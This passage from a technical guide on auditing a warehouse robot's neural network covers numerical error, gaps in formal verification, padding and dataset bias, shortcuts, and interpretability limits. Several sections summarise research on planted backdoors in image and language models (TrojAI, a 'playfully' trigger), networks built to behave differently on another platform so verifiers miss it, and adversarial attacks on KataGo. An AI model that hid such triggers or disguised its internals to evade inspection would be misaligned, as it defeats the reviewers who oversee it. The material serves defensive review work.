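To find where numerical error enters, the reviewer compares the deployed network with a high-precision run of the same weights. Both must receive identical input values. It is safer to save the image after resizing and colour conversion and use that copy for both runs than to give each program the original file, because two image-processing libraries can produce slightly different pixels. The reviewer also runs the deployed network several times, with restarts, to measure how much its results vary between runs.

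The reviewer compares the deployed network with a reference, usually a double-precision run on a CPU, and records the largest difference in activations at each layer. If the deployed network is quantised, the reviewer must first convert its integer activations back to real values using the right step size and zero point. Recording activations can change which calculations the software combines, so the reviewer should check that the final output is the same with recording on and off.

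A large difference at one layer may have begun several layers earlier. To separate new error from inherited error, the reviewer gives each deployed layer the reference activations as input and measures the difference again. The results for the robot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Layer | Difference in a normal run | Difference with reference activations as input |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
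| Second convolution | 0.0000006 | 0.0000003 |
| Third convolution | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Recurrent layer, first step | 0.009 | 0.0000002 |

The recurrent layer has the largest difference in normal use, but almost all of it comes from the third convolution. For the later time steps, the reviewer makes the same comparison twice, once with the deployed layer keeping its own hidden state and once with it receiving the reference hidden state at every step. If the difference grows only when the layer keeps its own state, the layer is accumulating or amplifying small errors over time.

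The next step is to decide whether rounding could explain the third convolution. For a direct sum of $n$ products in single precision, the error is at most about

$$n\cdot 2^{-24}\cdot\sum_i |x_i k_i|$$

With 576 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0003. A difference of 0.004 is more than ten times as large, so it probably has another cause. It could come from Winograd convolution, a less precise multiplication mode, or a software fault such as the altered normalisation step that Gorton found in a converted copy of InceptionV1.

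*Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) documents a numerical error in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. On one of its hardware backends, very large matrix multiplications could return wrong results with no error message. The researchers compared the results with a double-precision calculation on a CPU. They also used inputs whose values encoded their positions, so they could tell from a wrong output which inputs the software had read. A small robot may never multiply matrices that large, but the technique would help with a suspicious layer in a smaller network.

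Finally, the reviewer compares the difference in the output scores with the margin between the top two scores. If no score differs from the reference by more than $d$, the first choice can change only if the margin is $2d$ or less, because in the worst case the top score falls by $d$ and the second rises by $d$. With a largest difference of 0.009, numerical error cannot change the stop command on that image if the top scores are 2.3 and 2.1, but it might if they are 2.205 and 2.195. A recurrent network needs this check at every time step, because an error that leaves the current command unchanged could alter a later one.

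When the deployed network and the reference give different commands, either could be right, because quantisation corrects some errors by chance. A change from "stop" to "drive on" with a person in the aisle needs more attention than the reverse. If the commands match on every recording, the result still applies only to that hardware and software version.

### When a proof covers a different network

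A formal verifier tries to prove a property for a whole set of inputs instead of testing recordings one by one. For example, it might try to prove that changing every pixel by up to 10% of the full brightness range cannot alter the label. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true. But most verifiers treat the network as a formula with exact numbers, and the robot does not compute that formula exactly.

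In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this gap can invalidate a proof in practice. They ran a verifier on two small convolutional networks, then looked for images on which the running network contradicted a result the verifier had reported as proven. They found such images in 82 of 320 cases across five implementations of convolution. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the 82, although a fifth of the cases used it.

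The images were deliberately close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary proofs fail, but a proof should have no exceptions. Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger range of changes than necessary, or demanding a minimum margin, gives no guarantee unless someone has also bounded the error of both the verifier and the deployed network. An exact verifier would not solve the problem either, because its result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

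Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the criticism to verifiers that do account for their own rounding. These verifiers calculate a range guaranteed to contain the exact output, but the deployed output can still fall outside it if the robot adds the numbers in another order or at another precision. For the sum at the start of this section, a verifier that calculates $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ can correctly prove that the exact answer is 1, while a processor that adds the 1 first returns 0.

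The team then built networks whose behaviour depended on the platform. One recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits at one precision and 0.11% at another. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested failed to detect at least two of these networks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such an extreme change. The result is more relevant to a reviewer who receives a network from a supplier, because a valid proof about the ideal network would not rule out behaviour that someone had hidden this way.

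A proof applies to the robot only if it uses the robot's precision, rounding rules and order of calculation. Szász and colleagues think this is feasible if the platform always calculates in the same known order, and much harder if the order can vary. A GPU that selects its algorithms at start-up would be a poor candidate for such a proof. Neither study offers a ready-made verifier for ordinary deployed networks.

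Whole-number arithmetic could avoid this problem, since adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the totals fit in the available bits. Both teams call it a promising route to proofs that hold in practice. But experience with video compression suggests that not every eight-bit network works this way. Pärnamaa and colleagues found that some chips imitate eight-bit arithmetic with floating-point numbers, and that others differ in how they round or combine operations. They warn that quantised networks can diverge more than floating-point ones. A reviewer who receives a proof for a quantised network should therefore ask for evidence that the robot's chip reproduces the verified calculation bit for bit.

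## Finding bias from image position and from training data

A robot whose chip computes exactly as intended can still make the same mistake whenever a person stands in a certain part of the image or next to a certain object. People call this bias, a word with three meanings in this field. It can mean a systematic error that depends on where something appears in the image or on what else the image contains. In discussions of fairness, it means that a system works less well for some groups of people than for others. Programmers also use it for the constant that a layer adds to each sum before the activation function. This constant is an ordinary part of any network and needs no investigation of its own, but it helps cause systematic errors near the edges of an image.

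### How padding distorts the edges

Most convolutional layers pad their input with zeros. Take a map in which every value is 1, and a 3×3 kernel that averages the nine values beneath it. In the middle of the map the result is 1. At an edge, three of the nine values are padding, so the result is 6/9, or 0.67. (In a corner, five are padding and the result is 0.44.) If a second layer applies the same kernel, the edge falls to 0.56, and the row next to it falls to 0.89 because its average now includes the distorted edge. A third layer widens the band again:

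| Row | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| One row in | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Two rows in | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Three rows in | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a later layer discarded values below 0.6, it would discard the edge row from the second layer onwards, even though the original map was uniform. Mirror padding avoids this by filling the border with copies of the nearest real values, which keeps every average in the example at 1.

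In a ConvLSTM, the effect of padding can also spread over time, because the kernels between successive hidden states use padding too. With a 3×3 kernel, the band of affected cells along the border can widen by one cell per time step. On a 20×20 map, it could reach the middle after ten steps, or two seconds for a robot that runs its network five times a second. How noticeable the effect is there depends on the weights. A reviewer can check for it by giving the network a blank video and plotting the hidden state after each step.

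### The traffic light that disappeared

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced a detection failure to padding. A publicly available detector gave a high score to a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a driving video, then missed it completely in the next. The car had moved forward a little, so the main difference was that the light had shifted slightly up or down in the image.

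The detector predicts small objects from 512 channels in its eleventh convolutional layer. When the team averaged these channels over many road scenes, they saw faint lines that did not correspond to anything on the road. To remove the scenes' influence, they gave the network an all-zero image. In the first layer, all the products were zero, so each channel contained only its added constant, the same at every position. The second layer surrounded these non-zero maps with zeros, and a border one pixel wide appeared. The border grew thicker and more uneven in later layers, and by the eighth layer it was spreading inwards as lines.

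The last stage of the detector gives each position on a 45×80 grid a score for "traffic light", "background" and other classes. With the all-zero image, positions in a band near the top scored unusually high for background and unusually low for traffic light. The team then tried a real scene with a prominent traffic light inside this band, and the detector gave the light a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. Shifting the picture up or down, so that the light left the band, restored a high score. Finally, they placed a single traffic light at one location after another and found that the detector failed exactly where the band was.

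This is strong evidence, because only the position of the light changed between the test images. Alsallakh and colleagues found further evidence when they replaced the zeros with mirror padding. The scores became nearly uniform across the picture, and the detector found lights in its former blind spots. They also retrained the detector with mirror padding. Its average precision, which summarises how many lights it finds and how many false alarms it raises, rose from 49.58% to 57% by the usual standard for how closely a predicted box must match the real one. Average precision was measured over the whole image, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the blind band. The right and bottom edges remained difficult.

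Both tests are cheap enough for any review. For the warehouse robot, the reviewer would run an all-zero image to find suspicious bands, then move a picture of a person in a vest across the frame in small steps and plot the stop score. (The zeros have to reach the first layer as zeros. Many programs rescale pixels first, so the right test image may be grey rather than black.)

### Why one extra pixel can help

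The right and bottom edges were still difficult because the network used the padding on some sides and not on others. Suppose a 3-wide kernel moves two columns at a time over an image 224 pixels wide, with one column of zeros on each side. The padded image has 226 columns. The kernel uses the zeros in column 1, but its last position covers columns 223 to 225, so it never reaches the zeros in column 226. With an image 225 pixels wide, the last position covers columns 225 to 227, so the kernel uses the zeros on both sides.

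Many classifiers have five layers of this kind, and the imbalance can recur at each one. An image 224 pixels wide shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so every layer receives an even width. Starting from 225 pixels instead gives 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so the width each layer receives is odd. Such a network treats both sides equally if the image's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32.

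Image classifiers are traditionally trained on 224×224 images. At that size, the kernels meet zeros more often on the left and at the top, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average kernel in some layers had become lopsided. They retrained five classifiers at 225×225, adding one row and one column of constant values on randomly chosen sides so that the images contained no new information. The kernels became much more symmetrical, and accuracy rose by a small amount in all five networks, between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, with almost no extra computation. However, the best size depends on the network's design. VGG networks shrink their maps with 2×2 pooling and no padding, so 224 suits them better than 225.

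Three years later, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) still found in *Padding Aware Neurons* that zero padding was by far the most popular kind and that the alternatives were hardly used. They attribute this to its better scores when the training and test images come from the same source. It is also up to 50% faster, according to Alsallakh and colleagues. The Sokoban network that researchers analyzed in 2025 uses zero padding too. A reviewer should therefore expect zero padding and test for its effects.

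### Channels that detect the border

Some kernels learn to recognise the padding itself. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call the resulting channels padding aware neurons. To find them, they divided each channel's activations into five groups, one for each edge of the map and one for the centre. They compared each edge with the centre using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D=\max_a\big|F_{\text{edge}}(a)-F_{\text{centre}}(a)\big|$$

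where $F(a)$ is the share of activations at or below $a$. If 70% of the activations at the top edge are below −2, but only 10% of those in the centre are, then $D$ is at least 0.6.

An ordinary edge detector would also pass this test, because padding looks like an edge and most of a picture does not. The team therefore ran a second test, comparing the border activations with an equal number of the most extreme activations from the centre. A channel counted as padding aware if the border stood out in both tests, with a statistic above 0.5 in each.

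By this standard, there were 81 such channels in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), about 2% of the kernels examined. The count depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count to 193. The method also misses channels that detect the border indirectly, through the output of earlier layers. One ResNet-50 channel responded along the second row from the top, where its own kernel could not touch the padding, and stopped when the team changed the type of padding.

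To measure what the 81 channels do, the team switched only these channels in ResNet-50 to a form of mirror padding. As a control, they did the same to 81 other channels chosen at random from the same layers. Changing the padding-aware channels shifted the odds of most classes. "Cheetah" became about 10% more likely and "drum" about 9% less likely, while the control had little effect on most classes. But the two versions of the network disagreed on only 67 of the 5,000 images whose scores moved most (a tenth of the whole set). A shift in the scores changes the decision mainly when the margin between the top classes is small.

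Detecting the image border may help a network whose camera never moves, but it is more likely to be a weakness on a mobile robot. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that a single row or column of zeros anywhere in the image would activate these channels. They infer this from how the kernels work, not from a measured failure, but a damaged sensor or badly joined images could plausibly produce such a row. They recommend adding random rows and columns of zeros to the training images of safety-critical networks. A reviewer can also add them to the test images.

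### When the training images favour one position

Changing the padding will not remove a positional bias that comes from the data. For *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017), Palazzi, Abati and colleagues recorded where eight people looked while driving, across 555,000 frames of video. The drivers mostly looked at the point where the road meets the horizon, near the middle of the picture. A network could therefore score well by always predicting the middle, but it would be wrong when it matters most, such as when the driver is turning or overtaking.

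The team countered this in training by also showing the network random crops that covered less than a quarter of the picture, which moved the correct answer around. They tested the network separately on stretches of video where the driver looked away from the usual place to carry out a manoeuvre. They also measured how much better each prediction was than the average map from the training data. In simplified form, for a place where the driver really looked, the gain is

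$$\log_2\frac{P}{B}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the network gave to that place and $B$ is the probability in the average map. If the network gives it 0.02 and the average map 0.01, the gain is one bit. A network that has learned only the average scores zero.

Palazzi and colleagues compared their network, which looked at about two-thirds of a second of video, with an older one that had an LSTM. The older network's maps drifted towards the average, and they suspect that its long memory was the reason. They base this on looking at examples, so it is only a hint. It would still be worth checking whether a recurrent controller's hidden state gradually settles on whatever was most common in training.

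Positional bias can come from padding or from the training data, and each source needs a different repair. If a blind band moves or disappears when the reviewer changes the padding, padding is at least part of the cause. If the band stays where it was, the reviewer should plot where people appeared in the training images.

### Finding shortcuts by grouping attributions

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. Test images from the same source usually contain the same shortcut, so a good test score does not rule one out. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A convolutional network and an older type of image classifier did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions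 of 81.60% and 80.45% respectively.

Attribution maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied on the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which no one had noticed for almost a decade. When the team removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

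Thousands of attribution maps are too many to study one by one, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis to group them. It computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks all the maps to the same small size and links those that resemble each other. It then calculates eigenvalues from the pattern of links. If the maps form four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, so the user can tell from the gap how many groups to inspect. For the older classifier's horse photographs, the groups were a horse with its rider, wooden hurdles, a tag in an upright picture and a tag in a wide one.

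The method also exposed a shortcut in the convolutional network. To make the training photographs square, the software had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. On pictures of aeroplanes this mostly produced smooth blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this shortcut. They confirmed it by filling the space differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

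The grouping also depends on where a cue appears in the picture. The same tag formed two horse groups because its position varied with the picture's shape. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a pallet truck in a warehouse, might be scattered over many small groups or form none. Cropping each attribution map around its strongest region first, or grouping channel activations instead of maps, would help. A person must still look at each group and judge whether something is wrong with it.

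### A medical audit, and newer tools

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Marcus Badgeley and colleagues audited a convolutional network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. They measured performance as the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Performance was 0.78 on an ordinary test set. It fell to 0.67 when the team selected test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in traits such as age. When they also matched hospital factors, such as the scanner model, it fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing.

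The network had apparently learned more about which patients tend to have fractures, and how hospitals treat them, than about what a fracture looks like. Matching may also have left the team with harder cases, but that is unlikely to explain why performance fell to chance. The team found the bias mainly through its choice of test images, which a reviewer could have made without access to the network's activations.

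Recent work tries to combine finding a shortcut with removing it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, which Frederik Pahde and colleagues published in 2025, describes a partly automated process that finds the affected images, locates the cue in the network's activations and then corrects the network. The team tested it on four medical datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. Reviewers can also find possible cues in masks and circuits, such as the dog's leash that the EXP-CAM mask kept, or the hands and wrists whose channels the 2026 certified circuits left undecided. To confirm that the network relies on such a cue, someone has to remove it and measure the effect.

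### Suppressing a suspected shortcut

Suppose the grouped attributions suggest that the warehouse robot recognises people partly by the pallet trucks they pull. The reviewer uses the methods described earlier to label the channels involved, then measures how much the network relies on this cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance by adding the cue to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to the class in question, then calculating the share that switch to that class. For the robot, the reviewer would insert a pallet truck into pictures of empty aisles and count how often the command changes to "stop".

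To suppress the cue, the reviewer can hold its channel at the average value it has on images without the cue. If the cue is spread over several channels, the reviewer can remove its direction from the activations $a$ instead:

$$a'=a-\big[(a-\mu)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector in the cue's direction, and $\mu$ is the average activation on images without the cue. With $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $\mu=(1,\,1)$ and $a=(3,\,2)$, the amount of the cue is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the corrected activations are (1.8, 0.4). If the network represents vests in a similar direction, the correction will weaken the vest signal too. Suppressing a random direction by a similar amount gives a useful comparison.

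The reviewer then counts stop commands with and without the cue. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Person present | Pallet truck present | Stops, original network | Stops, cue suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 96% |
| Yes | No | 81% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 34% | 6% |
| No | No | 2% | 2% |

The original network misses 19% of people without a truck. If 90% of the people in the test images have one, the overall detection rate is still 97.2%, which hides the problem. Suppression removes most of the false stops for unattended trucks but lowers overall detection to 94.4%, so an engineer who looked only at that rate would reject the change. It also does almost nothing to improve detection of people without trucks, because it removes a bad source of evidence without supplying a better one. To learn a better one, the network needs training images of people without trucks.

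### Unequal errors between groups

To find out whether a system works equally well for different people, the reviewer has to measure its error rate for each group. If the robot stops for 99% of people on foot but only 93% of wheelchair users, no explanation of its channels makes that difference acceptable. Such an explanation helps the reviewer find where the difference arises and decide what to do about it.

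The reviewer can compare average activations for the two groups layer by layer, using pictures taken at the same distances and in the same light. If the gap first appears in a late layer, where a channel responds to the shape of an upright body, the training data probably contained too few wheelchair users. If another group's errors came from dark clothing that hardly registers even in the first layer, better lighting or a different camera might help more than retraining. The reviewer should test either explanation by changing the relevant activation and checking whether the gap closes.

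Finding a sensitive attribute, such as sex or skin colour, in a network's activations does not show that the network discriminates, because images are full of such information. Using only the X-rays, Badgeley and colleagues could predict all five patient traits and all 14 hospital variables they tried. A probe may therefore find an attribute in a network that does not use it, just as a probe can detect daylight when daylight has no effect on the stop score.

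A network can ignore an attribute and still treat groups unequally. Suppose a medical network reports a disease when its evidence $d$ exceeds 1, and $d$ averages 1.4 for sick patients in one group but 0.8 in a second group because the disease looks fainter in the second group's scans. A network that uses only $d$ will miss most sick patients in the second group. Adding 0.6 for members of that group would make the averages equal, but the network would have to use the attribute to do this. Whether it should is a medical and legal question. A reviewer who checked only that the attribute had no effect would approve the network that misses most of the second group's sick patients.

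A reviewer can test whether a network uses an attribute by changing only that attribute in the image, for instance by rendering the same person in the same pose with a different skin colour. Removing the attribute's direction from the activations is less conclusive, because other features may lie in nearly the same direction. With either test, the reviewer still has to measure the error rates for each group directly.

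### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

Much of the procedure so far starts from a suspicion, and Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without one. They planted cues in three sets of images: X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared only with one class. The team therefore knew for certain which of the networks they trained relied on a cue and which did not.

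Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they often highlighted it when the network ignored it too. None of the attribution methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. A method that scores user-defined concepts raised fewer false alarms, but it also failed on the blur, and it cannot score a concept that nobody has thought to define.

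For cues that the user does not know about, the team compared maps from networks that relied on the cue with maps from normal networks, using images without the cue. They concluded that the maps were not useful for warning users. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the maps did differ for plain gradients on the hand X-rays. Their similarity was 0.37, within the 0.2 to 0.4 range that the researchers call weak. However, the difference does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, and a reviewer normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with.

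The more direct evidence is a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
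|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group to reject the faulty network had both a warning and the concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but cannot be relied on to reveal a new one. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since people with attribution maps or concept scores rated the faulty network a point lower than the normal one. But its median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a clear enough signal for a safety review.

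Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. On simple images of white shapes, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with attribution maps, compared with 50% for guessing. On computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, it was right 99–100% of the time, even for images that had nothing to do with the cue and in which a person could see nothing unusual.

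This shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's explanations. It doesn't yet give reviewers a way to find unknown shortcuts, because Cardozo and colleagues had to know each cue to train the 200 example networks. It would be more convincing to train the classifier on some cues and test it on a different one. The images were also far simpler than what a robot's camera records.

The aeroplane shortcut is a better reply, because nobody had suspected it and Lapuschkin and colleagues found it in a real network by grouping attribution maps. The results may differ because Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unknown cues uses images without the cue, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at many photographs together, and the cue was common in them. A reviewer of the robot should therefore ask for the training footage as well as the test set, and group the attributions for every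 kind of command. Even then, a cue such as a blurred background may not be recognisable on a map. For cues of that kind, the reviewer would do better to compare error rates between cameras, warehouses and times of day.

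## Why an internal account cannot rule out failures

Suppose that the review of the warehouse robot has gone well. The reviewer has labelled the vest channel, traced the memory of a person behind a shelf, confirmed both by intervention, and found no serious numerical error or shortcut. It is tempting to conclude that the robot will not run into anyone. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The account is true, so the components do what it describes.
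2. The account is complete, so nothing it leaves out can change the behaviour that matters.
3. The account holds for inputs that nobody has tested.
4. The reviewer can foresee what the mechanism will do in the world.

A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the four premises may be only 60% sure that all of them hold, because the four 10% chances of error add up to 40% if no two errors can occur together. For some of the premises, 90% is a generous estimate.

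### What an account leaves out

Several accounts can fit the same network, so it is hard to establish even that an account is true. It is harder to establish that an account is complete, as research on some very small networks shows. These networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging four cards. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the single one that has the same effect as both in sequence. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers published an explanation in 2023, others called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and a third team then found both incomplete. The third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that the networks had learned a small set of vectors, and that each element of the group rearranges the vectors within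 that set. In one network the vectors formed a tetrahedron. Both earlier teams had missed this structure, even though these networks are far simpler than any that steers a robot.

An omission can also be invisible to every test the reviewer runs. Suppose the robot's stop score is

$$s=3v-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-4)$$

where $v$ is the vest channel and $u$ responds to flashing lights. If $u$ stays below 4 in every test image, the account "the stop score is three times the vest channel" reproduces the output exactly. Its faithfulness score is 1, and ablating $u$ changes nothing. Then a forklift with a bright beacon pulls up beside a worker, $u$ reaches 5 while $v$ is 1, the score falls from 3 to −2, and the robot drives on.

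Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit can be sufficient for the behaviour in the test examples and still miss edge cases and redundant pathways. They recommend that reports state the share of the network that the analysis covered and word negative findings accordingly. For the robot, that would mean writing "among the tenth of channels with the highest attribution scores, none suppressed the stop command in these 2,000 images" instead of "no channel suppresses the stop command", which is much more reassuring but goes beyond the evidence.

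### How many planted faults people find

To measure how often interpretability tools miss faults, researchers need networks whose faults they already know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier. Each fault links a trigger to a wrong answer. Four of the triggers are small pictures pasted onto the image, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which makes the network label any picture "ice cream". The other four are everyday objects, so the network may label a photograph containing a fork "cicada".

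One study tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger. A useful attribution map should have highlighted the trigger, but most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The test was easier than a real review, because a reviewer looking for an unknown fault has no images known to contain its trigger.

Methods that synthesise images can work without examples of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them, including two of their own, with 1,000 participants. Each participant saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and had to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who did not recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. No method reliably helped people identify the triggers that were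 visual styles, although those triggers worked on 82–100% of images.

Casper and colleagues picked the ten internal channels that most increased the wrong answer and synthesised an image for each. These images helped people less than images made for the output itself, which is discouraging for anyone who reviews a network channel by channel. Their explanation is that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many channels, and that each of those channels also responds to irrelevant things.

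The benchmark could understate or overstate how well a tool would work in a real review. The participants were not experts, but they had a list of options, and planted faults tend to be stronger than accidental ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a tool's failure on this test should count against it.

Results improved the following year. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest to beat the 49% record and to identify four more faults whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record. It trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. All five entries also guessed the secret triggers:

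| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Found | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | Found | "Basket" | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

*TextCAVs* (2024) presents one of the two methods that found all four faults. It converts words into directions in the network's activations and measures how strongly each direction affects an output, so an expert can test a new suspicion by typing it. This is progress, and a reviewer should consider using such tools. But the entrants knew how many faults there were and what kind of trigger to look for. RFLA-Gen2 and the automated version of TextCAVs also compared the faulty network with a clean one, which the robot's reviewer probably does not have. Triggers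 based on visual style remained hard to find.

A detection rate also determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot's network contains a certain kind of fault, and that the reviewer's tool would find it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.58}{0.2\times0.58+0.8}\approx 0.13$$

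Finding nothing in the search reduces the chance of a fault from 20% to 13%. With a detection rate of 90%, the chance would fall to about 2%. If the tool never finds that kind of fault, such as a visual style, the chance would still be 20%. Without a measured detection rate for faults like the one in question, a reviewer cannot calculate how much an empty search lowers the chance.

The largest project on planted faults is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect such faults. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, which is fast but works much less well on large networks. The other works backwards from a wrong answer to find an input that triggers it, which was arguably more successful but needed more computation.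 Methods that worked for images often failed for language. Removing a fault without harming the network is still an unsolved problem, and nobody can be certain afterwards that the network is free of planted faults. The project also found that ordinary shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, can potentially be exploited like planted faults.

Reese and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would reveal a fault in a language model that gave a wrong answer whenever the word "playfully" appeared. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers, and did the same for a clean model. Many of the features looked meaningful, with themes such as quantity or music. If one of them represented the fault, the trigger word should have changed the active features more in the faulty model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but harmless text did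 too, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had captured the fault. They compared only two models, and a better autoencoder might succeed, but in this test, finding many meaningful features did not reveal a fault that the researchers knew was there.

None of these faults was designed to escape an inspection of the network's internals. But a developer who wanted to mislead a reviewer could try to make a harmful network's internals look harmless, so an account deserves less trust if the supplier has a motive to deceive.

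### The Go program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a convolutional network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. Professionals and amateurs have used it since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a simple strategy that beats it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

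Researchers found this failure by training a second program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker had access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights. It first learned to make KataGo end the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained the attacker again, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

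The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

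The team looked inside the network only after that. They built pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one, often by changing the colour of a single stone. The change hardly affected the state of the game. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. In a good control, where the ring was already broken in both positions, moving a stone had no such effect. But the two versions of KataGo began to diverge several layers earlier, so layer 26 may show only the consequences of the error. The team did not establish the root cause of the error or show through any intervention that these channels produce it.

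This analysis would have been very hard to do before the attack was found. The network has roughly 10,000 channels, and someone who hadn't seen the games the attack won would have had no reason to compare complete rings with broken ones. But nobody had a detailed internal account of KataGo before the attack, so the case does not show such an account failing. It is stronger evidence against relying on good average performance and against assuming that years of expert use will expose a simple weakness.

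KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost almost every game. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more ambitious defences:

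- KataGo continued to train on ring positions, including new ones that players and researchers had found. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat an earlier version with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the last round won 42% at 65,536.
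- They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

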